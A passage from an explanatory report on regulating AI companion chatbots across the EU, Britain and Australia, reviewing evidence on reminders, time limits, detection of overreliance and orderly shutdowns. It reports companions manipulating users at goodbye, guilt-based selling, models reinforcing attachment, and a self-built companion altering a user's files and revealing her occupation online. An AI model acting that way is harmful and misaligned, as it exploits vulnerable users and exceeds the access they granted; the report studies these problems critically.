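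Galissaire doubts that parents can handle this responsibility, and cites a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Among the children of that age who used generative AI, 14% confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to guide their children's use. Half of regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers, but Galissaire warns that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion.

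The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, supports covering companions and general chatbots together. Its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) asks for clearer definitions and independent verification. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to the Act, so it places no duties on Nico's maker yet.

Until then, protection for minors depends partly on where a chatbot appears. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, explains that the Digital Services Act already requires online platforms open to minors to keep them safe. The European Commission (2026) told Parliament that its guidelines on that duty recommend safeguards for some AI features. A social network that put Nico among a teenager's contacts would have to consider those safeguards. The same character in a stand-alone assistant, where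 users share nothing with one another, would probably fall outside the duty.

### Would the Digital Fairness Act cover companions?

The KIDS Act would change nothing for adults who become attached to Nico. The Digital Fairness Act, a proposed consumer law, could help them through its general rules. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) names social media, shops, streaming and games among the services the law would cover, but does not mention chatbots. However, Article 10 would ban any trader with an online interface from making it deceptive or manipulative, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). That would include companies that sell chatbot subscriptions.

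The ban would apply most clearly to Nico's shop. If the character said "Buy me the blue coat, or I'll think you've stopped caring", the company would be using affection to sell an outfit. A regulator could treat this as manipulation without proving significant harm. It is less certain whether an affectionate message with nothing for sale would count, or whether a conversation is an "interface".

The proposal would also change the legal test for a vulnerable consumer to include a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair someone's judgment, which could describe a user who has just lost a spouse. A separate rule would ban harmful personalised prices based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is vulnerable. Most shops could plausibly say they did not know about a bereavement, but Nico's maker might have it stored in the character's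 memory.

The Commission could investigate widespread violations itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force, but Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough where AI agents are involved.

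### The gap in Britain's Online Safety Act

The UK Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023 mainly to regulate search engines and services where users encounter one another's content. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, explained in an open letter in November 2024 how it applies to chatbots. The Act covers services that let users share a chatbot's output, publish their own chatbots or search across websites. Tools that can generate pornography also need highly effective age checks, but the Act's definition of regulated pornography excludes text-only content.

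Most of these rules might not apply to Nico, and whether they do depends little on how attached a user might become. The Act would apply if a user had created the character and published it for others. Because the company wrote Nico and each person talks to it privately, the Act would apply only if the assistant also searched the live internet or let users share its replies. Sexual images of Nico could trigger the age checks, but erotic text alone would not.

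The limits became a practical problem in 2026, when Ofcom investigated X over sexualised images that Grok had created. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) acknowledges that Ofcom could not investigate the stand-alone Grok service in the same way. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to extend the rules, and on December 8 they opened a seven-week consultation on how to use that power. They plan to put regulations before Parliament in 2027.

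Once covered, Nico's maker would have to assess the risk that the character produces illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or encouragement to suicide, and take steps to reduce that risk. Ofcom could fine a company that failed to do so up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The plan would not require the company to stop Nico from telling users it misses them, because that is legal.

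Research on British teenagers suggests that illegal content is only part of the problem. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that both children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* describes a 2025 survey of 1,009 companion users aged 13 to 18 and argues that teenagers use these systems more as confidants than as lovers. The researchers must have defined companions broadly, because 79% of the teenagers they screened counted as users. The argument is still relevant to the consultation, since a chatbot that tells a lonely teenager "no one else will understand" may not be producing illegal content.

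### Australia's age checks

Australia already requires age checks for some companion chatbots. Under its online safety law, industry bodies draft codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, can make them enforceable by registering them. The commissioner registered codes that cover companion chatbots on September 9, 2025, and they took effect on March 9, 2026. The codes are meant to keep children away from sexually explicit material, serious violence and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

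A company whose companion can produce sexually explicit material must confirm that users are adults before giving them access to it. Acceptable methods include photo identification, facial age estimation, credit card checks and digital identity wallets, but asking for a date of birth is not enough. Penalties for violations can reach A$49.5 million.

Nico's maker therefore faces a firmer requirement in Australia than in Britain. It would have to replace the birth-date question or keep the character from producing erotic text. If it chose the second option, the codes would do little about Nico's memory, jealousy or messages after a day of silence. Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts would not address those features, because it applies to services where users interact with one another.

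eSafety's early action focused on dedicated companion apps. In October 2025 it ordered the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they protected children. These were demands for information and not findings that anyone had broken the new codes, which had not yet taken effect. The regulator also examined Grok in January 2026, but over sexualised images of real people rather than its companions.

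The rules do seem to have affected at least one general assistant, since Grok's current terms single out Australia for age assurance.

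## Which safeguards work: reminders, time limits, detection and orderly closure

Age checks such as Australia's control who can use a companion. Lawmakers and companies also rely on safeguards for people who already have one, such as reminders that the chatbot is an AI and advance notice before it is shut down. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards directly, but much of the evidence comes from studies of related technologies, such as social media and writing software.

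### Reminders that the chatbot is an AI

New York's first companion law requires operators to tell users at least every three hours that they are not communicating with a human. The reminder can help someone who has mistaken a chatbot for a person. Lawmakers also hope it will weaken attachment, on the theory that people feel less close to a partner when they remember it cannot feel anything.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper that disputes this theory. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who wrote the paper, point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to. Many confide in a chatbot because a machine will not judge them or spread gossip at school, and confiding makes people feel closer, so a reminder could strengthen the bond. It could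 also hurt an isolated person by stressing that their one source of support isn't human. The researchers fear that in the most extreme cases it could prompt suicidal thoughts in a user who wants to join the companion in its own reality.

Their claim that knowing a companion is an AI does not prevent attachment has good support, including the "bounded personhood" that Manoli and colleagues found. Even people who program their own companions become attached to them. One woman interviewed by Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, said she knew AI had no consciousness but that hers felt like a being with a soul. The claim that reminders cause harm is weaker, because it rests on related research and individual cases rather than a trial of reminders.

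Researchers also disagree about when to give reminders. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of earlier research, suggests giving them during emotionally charged exchanges. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo consider a conversation about loneliness one of the riskier times to give them. A trial that randomly varied the timing of reminders could settle this. Until then, a short notice at the start of a conversation seems sensible, while interrupting a distressed user on a fixed schedule is harder to justify.

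Scripted crisis messages can backfire. A user quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) said that a chatbot's switch to generic crisis responses felt impersonal and made things worse. This is a reason to improve the messages rather than remove them, since someone in danger may still need the crisis line's number.

### Breaks and time limits

Break prompts are meant to interrupt use that has become automatic, and time limits are meant to keep chatbot use from crowding out sleep, work and time with other people. China requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Adam's Law in California will limit children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day.

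These thresholds affect only heavy users. In the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, every participant averaged less than half an hour a day, so a two-hour reminder would rarely have appeared. A rule about continuous use also does not cover someone who talks to a companion for 50 minutes six times a day. California's daily limit would apply to a child who did this, unless the child moved to another app.

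The closest thing to a trial of breaks is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, which tested a much longer break than any prompt suggests. The researchers enrolled 625 ChatGPT users from the 2,895 people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They assigned some to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day, so that both groups would feel they had taken part in a break.

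Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect. That group also met people in person more often. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot, though 42% of those who described their social lives reported little or no change. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. The researchers found no significant effect on participants' emotional state or broader wellbeing.

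This supports the idea that time away from AI can bring people back into contact with others. It doesn't show that a pop-up would do the same, because the researchers blocked the services and paid an $80 bonus to those who complied with the two-week break. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so few resembled someone with an AI partner. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), and the researchers had to correct for this difference statistically.

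People with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from stopping, but people who used it for more minutes each day did not benefit more. If this also holds for companions, a daily limit may target the wrong people.

Small obstacles have had mixed results in other settings. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, cite research in which delays and lockouts reduced mindless scrolling on social media but annoyed users. In their own study, 24 people did writing tasks with six kinds of obstacle, such as having to hold down four keys to see a reply. All six made the work slower and more demanding. The researchers had already dropped longer lockouts because they might feel punitive. A companion that locks in the middle of a confession would probably feel worse, so a limit should at least warn the user and let the conversation finish.

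### Rules for how the model behaves

A company can also change what the chatbot says. Common rules are that it must not claim to love users or make them feel guilty for leaving, and that it must encourage contact with other people.

Farewells are a good place to test such rules. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and two colleagues examined 1,200 farewells in six popular companion apps. The companion replied to roughly 40% of them with one of six manipulative tactics, such as acting hurt that the user was leaving so soon, mentioning a selfie the user had not seen, or describing grabbing the user's arm. One of the apps, the wellness-oriented Flourish, used none of them, so a companion does not need such tactics to function.

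The team then ran experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased chat activity after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the effect. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app. A company that measures only session length would count the extra messages as a success and miss the greater risk of losing users.

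China requires a service to stop promptly when the user asks to leave, which directly addresses chatbot replies that discourage users from leaving. Compliance is easy to check, because a regulator can send a thousand goodbye messages and count such replies.

*INTIMA* (2025), by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face, tested general-purpose models more broadly. The benchmark has 368 prompts covering 31 companionship behaviours, such as a user giving the chatbot a name or expressing love for it. It classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or doing neither. All four models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4) reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

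Those models are now old, and the benchmark does not measure whether a warm reply harms anyone. In more recent tests by Common Sense Media, in 2026, ChatGPT for Teens refused direct requests for romance but could still answer as a partner when a question only assumed a relationship.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, making the model less relationship-seeking reduced attachment, which is the best reason to think such rules would do the same if models followed them. But people would still confide in chatbots, and companies would still hold their private information. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants' comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 across all versions of the model, well above the other measures of attachment.

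Encouraging users to seek human contact makes sense because *Living with AI Companions* linked sustained companionship with chatbots to less interaction with people. But in the chats that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, one woman became more distressed when a companion called Lexa urged her to see a therapist, which reminded her that she could not afford one. At another point she followed Lexa's advice to talk to other people and said it had helped. Whether such advice helps depends on which people and services the user can reach.

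### Detecting overreliance

All the safeguards so far treat users much alike. A detector could find the people whose reliance is becoming a problem. Nguyen and colleagues published the most detailed attempt in November 2026. Their taxonomy lists 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance, including letting the AI judge one's feelings, calling it irreplaceable and fearing that an update will change it. They separately list 35 harms to the individual, to particular relationships or to the person's wider social life.

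Three to five people coded each donated Replika and Character.AI transcript, and a label stayed only if most coders agreed. The team then tested whether three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could recognise each of the 14 behaviours in single messages. At least one set-up met the team's standard for 12 of the behaviours.

The detectors failed on two behaviours, finding no examples of users saying they no longer needed to talk to other people or reporting that they could not stop. Both are among the most worrying behaviours on the list. The data contained only five examples of the first and one of the second, so the test is weak evidence of how well a detector could do with more data. Treating the AI as a genuine companion, the behaviour found in the most transcripts, was the hardest of the other 12 to detect. The most common label was for sharing details of one's private life,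 which many people do with no sign of dependence.

The test was also easier than real use in some ways. The models could read up to five messages after the one they were judging, which a live detector could not. The researchers had also removed pure storytelling by hand, whereas a company would have to separate fiction from real disclosures automatically.

False alarms are the other difficulty. The paper does not state a false-alarm rate, but its results are enough to calculate one. The best detector for emotional dependence found 77.5% of the relevant messages, and 79.3% of its flags were correct. The test used four messages without the behaviour for every message with it. For 100 dependent messages and 400 others:

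$$\text{false flags} = \frac{77.5}{0.793} - 77.5 \approx 20, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{20}{400} = 5\%$$

In the full set of transcripts, only 1.4% of users' messages showed this kind of dependence. The table applies the detector to two hypothetical services. The daily total of 1 million messages and the assistant's 0.1% rate are assumptions.

| | Companion app | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
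| Messages showing dependence | 14,000 (1.4%) | 1,000 (0.1%, assumed) |
| Correct flags | 10,850 | 775 |
| False flags | 49,300 | 49,950 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 18% | 1.5% |

Most flags are wrong in both services because nearly all the messages are harmless and 5% of those are flagged by mistake. The real false-alarm rate may be lower, since half of the test's harmless messages were deliberately difficult cases. At 1%, about half of the companion app's flags would be correct, but only 7% of the assistant's.

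A single flag should therefore trigger very little action. If the detector's errors were independent, a 5% false-flag rate would give someone who sent 50 harmless messages a 92% chance of being flagged at least once. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on recurring patterns and matching the response to the behaviour. For example, if a user keeps asking the chatbot to judge their feelings, the chatbot might first ask what they think. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that stronger measures need stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify high-stakes measures such as contacting a third party.

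Looking for patterns also means analysing months of intimate conversations. The researchers warn that this could become surveillance, especially if a company reused the results to increase engagement. From those results, a company could tell which users cannot bear to leave and would therefore be easiest to persuade to pay. Keeping safety data separate from marketing is therefore as important as the detector's accuracy.

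### Inside the assistant or in a separate app

Moving companions to a separate app, as ByteDance did with Maoxiang, lets a company apply stricter rules to them alone and makes it clearer to users what they are opening. But the separate app depends on companionship for its income, while an assistant can earn money from other uses.

Existing companion apps suggest that this drawback is serious. Rauh and colleagues recorded scripted use of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, before and after paying, and looked for dark patterns, meaning designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. They found substantial numbers in all five apps, including a total of 87 in the category of misleading or hidden information. Linky has slot-machine games, and HiWaifu suggests similar characters when a user closes a chat. The researchers chose these apps for their popularity, and a better-run separate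 app is possible, but separation alone does not remove the pressure to keep people talking.

A company that moved only romantic partners to a new app would also leave other forms of companionship, such as AI coaches, in the assistant. In the posts that Agarwal and colleagues studied, disruption to daily life was linked more often with AI coaches than with romantic partners, and 73% of all the interactions involved some form of support. The assistant would still need rules about guilt, dependence and human contact, whichever arrangement the company chose.

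### Companions that users build themselves

Removing characters has even less effect on people who build their own. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had turned general-purpose models into companions by adding memory files, timers or tools, and nine described theirs as romantic partners. Six had no programming experience when they began, so a determined user can do this without being an engineer. The researchers recruited people who had already succeeded, so we can't infer from the study how many others would manage it.

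These companions can act while the user is away. A timer triggers the model, which then selects an action. One participant's companion looked up a school she had once said she regretted not attending. She had programmed the timer herself, but she regarded the search as his own decision and was moved by it. The companion did not come from a character menu, so a company could delete every character it offers without affecting this relationship.

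The researchers also read the code of 12 open-source projects for building companions and assistants. Many used the same mechanisms for different purposes. For example, the assistant GAIA contacts the user about reminders and tasks, while the companion Miru may send a greeting after the user has been silent for a long time. This makes it hard to ban the tools for building companions without also banning useful assistants.

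A safeguard's strength depended on whether code enforced it or the model had to follow it. N.E.K.O, another companion, has code that pauses messages after the user says goodbye. GAIA's prompt includes an instruction not to repeat offers that the user has declined, but no code enforces it. In dylan-heartbeat, the model has to produce a special marker to stay silent, and anything else it writes goes to the user's phone. Feng and colleagues recommend storing a refusal as a fixed rule, making silence the default and asking for confirmation before actions such as purchases. They did not run the programs, so their findings describe the designs rather than how often the safeguards fail.

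Users set their own limits, often after something had gone wrong. One woman restricted her companion to read-only access after it altered files on her computer. Another made hers delete a forum post in which it had revealed her occupation. Model developers still have some influence, because the rules they train into a model apply to every companion built on it.

### Closing a companion in an orderly way

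Companies will continue to withdraw companions, sometimes for good reasons. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research cited by Nguyen and colleagues. Better procedures could reduce this distress, and most are simple and inexpensive.

Warnings can begin long before a closure. Nguyen and colleagues suggest warning users who show repeated distress about the relationship that their companion's memory, personality or behaviour may change. Telling every user when they create a companion would be fairer. Notice of the closure itself should give people enough time to save their records and arrange other support. No study has established how much notice is enough, but people with tens of thousands of messages need more than the six days that Qwen gave.

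An export should include the companion's standing instructions and stored memories as well as the chat history, because they also shape its manner. Feng and colleagues found that some companions save conclusions about users that the users never confirmed. People should be able to read and correct these before taking them elsewhere. Providers should also explain what deletion does, because several of the systems kept old records in storage after making them unavailable to the companion.

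A companion can seem different after migration even when every file survives. One of the women Feng and colleagues interviewed found that her companion no longer interpreted its memories or expressed itself as it used to, and she suspected that the underlying model had changed. She tried repairing the code and lowering her expectations, then put the system aside. Companies that offer transfers should therefore let users try the new version while the old one still works, and should not promise that it will be the same companion.

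Gradual change may be easier to accept. Character.AI lowered its daily limit for teenagers in steps before ending open-ended chat. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues on imaginary updates, the option to return to the old version reduced mourning after a companion turned cold. Neither case includes a comparison of gradual and sudden closure, so the benefit of tapering remains a reasonable guess. A company could test it by randomly assigning users to different closure schedules.

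Users may also need support from people. After Replika's 2023 update, volunteer moderators on Reddit posted suicide prevention hotlines. A company could instead provide trained staff for the weeks around a closure and make sure that, in its last conversations, the companion does not beg the user to stay.

A company should skip the long notice period when the danger is urgent. If a character is having sexual conversations with children, the company should stop those conversations the same day. It can still keep the chat history available, explain what happened and offer help, because none of that requires the character to keep talking.
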